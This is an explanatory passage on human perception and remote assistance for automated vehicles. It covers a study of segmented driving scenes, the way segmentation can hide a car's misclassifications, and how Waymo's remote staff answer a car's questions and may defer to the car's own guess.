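*How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* (Cohen, Borowsky and Lanir, 2025) reports two user studies of hazard perception and situation awareness, using driving scenes with objects coloured by type. When only selected types of object were coloured, people often did as well as with a realistic view, and sometimes better, perhaps because the colours made the important objects stand out.

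But segmentation can also add errors that are hard to spot. A blurred picture looks blurred, so the driver knows she might be missing something. A fully segmented picture shows only the software's classification of the street, so if the software mistakes a pedestrian for part of the road, the driver sees an empty stretch of road with nothing to suggest a mistake.

Viewers of the windscreen overlays, by contrast, could notice mistakes because they could still see the real street. A partly segmented picture may also let drivers notice mistakes if the rest of it is ordinary video. Researchers could test this by showing drivers scenes that include pedestrians the software missed, and counting how many the drivers notice with each type of picture.

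### Answering a driverless taxi's questions

Remote staff can also help a car without steering it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, explained in 2024 that a car in a confusing situation can send staff a question, such as which lane a row of traffic cones is meant to close. The person can look at live pictures from the car's cameras before answering. Waymo says the car remains in control throughout and does not rely only on the answer.

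With this arrangement, a person's mistake can cause the machine to make one. Suppose a car has stopped behind a school bus and prompts a remote assistant to say whether the bus's warning lights are flashing. Glare hides the lights in the camera image, so the assistant answers no. If the car accepts the answer, it may drive past the bus, even though it was right to stop.

The wording of the question also affects what the assistant looks for. If she is asked only whether the lights are on, she may not notice a child stepping out from behind the bus. A broader question, such as whether it is safe to pass, would encourage her to look at the whole scene but would take longer to answer.

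Remote assistance also can't help with a hazard if the car doesn't request it in time. In Tempe, the software recognised the emergency too late for a remote assistant to look at the pictures and reply. The method works best when the car has recognised a problem and can safely wait.

Testing how well assistants answer should be fairly easy, because most of the questions are about facts. A company could show its staff recorded scenes with known answers, including some in which the car had misclassified something, and vary whether the staff see the car's own guess. An assistant who reads "probably not a school bus" beside the picture may simply agree, much as most of the drone experts accepted that a person was present when no one was there.
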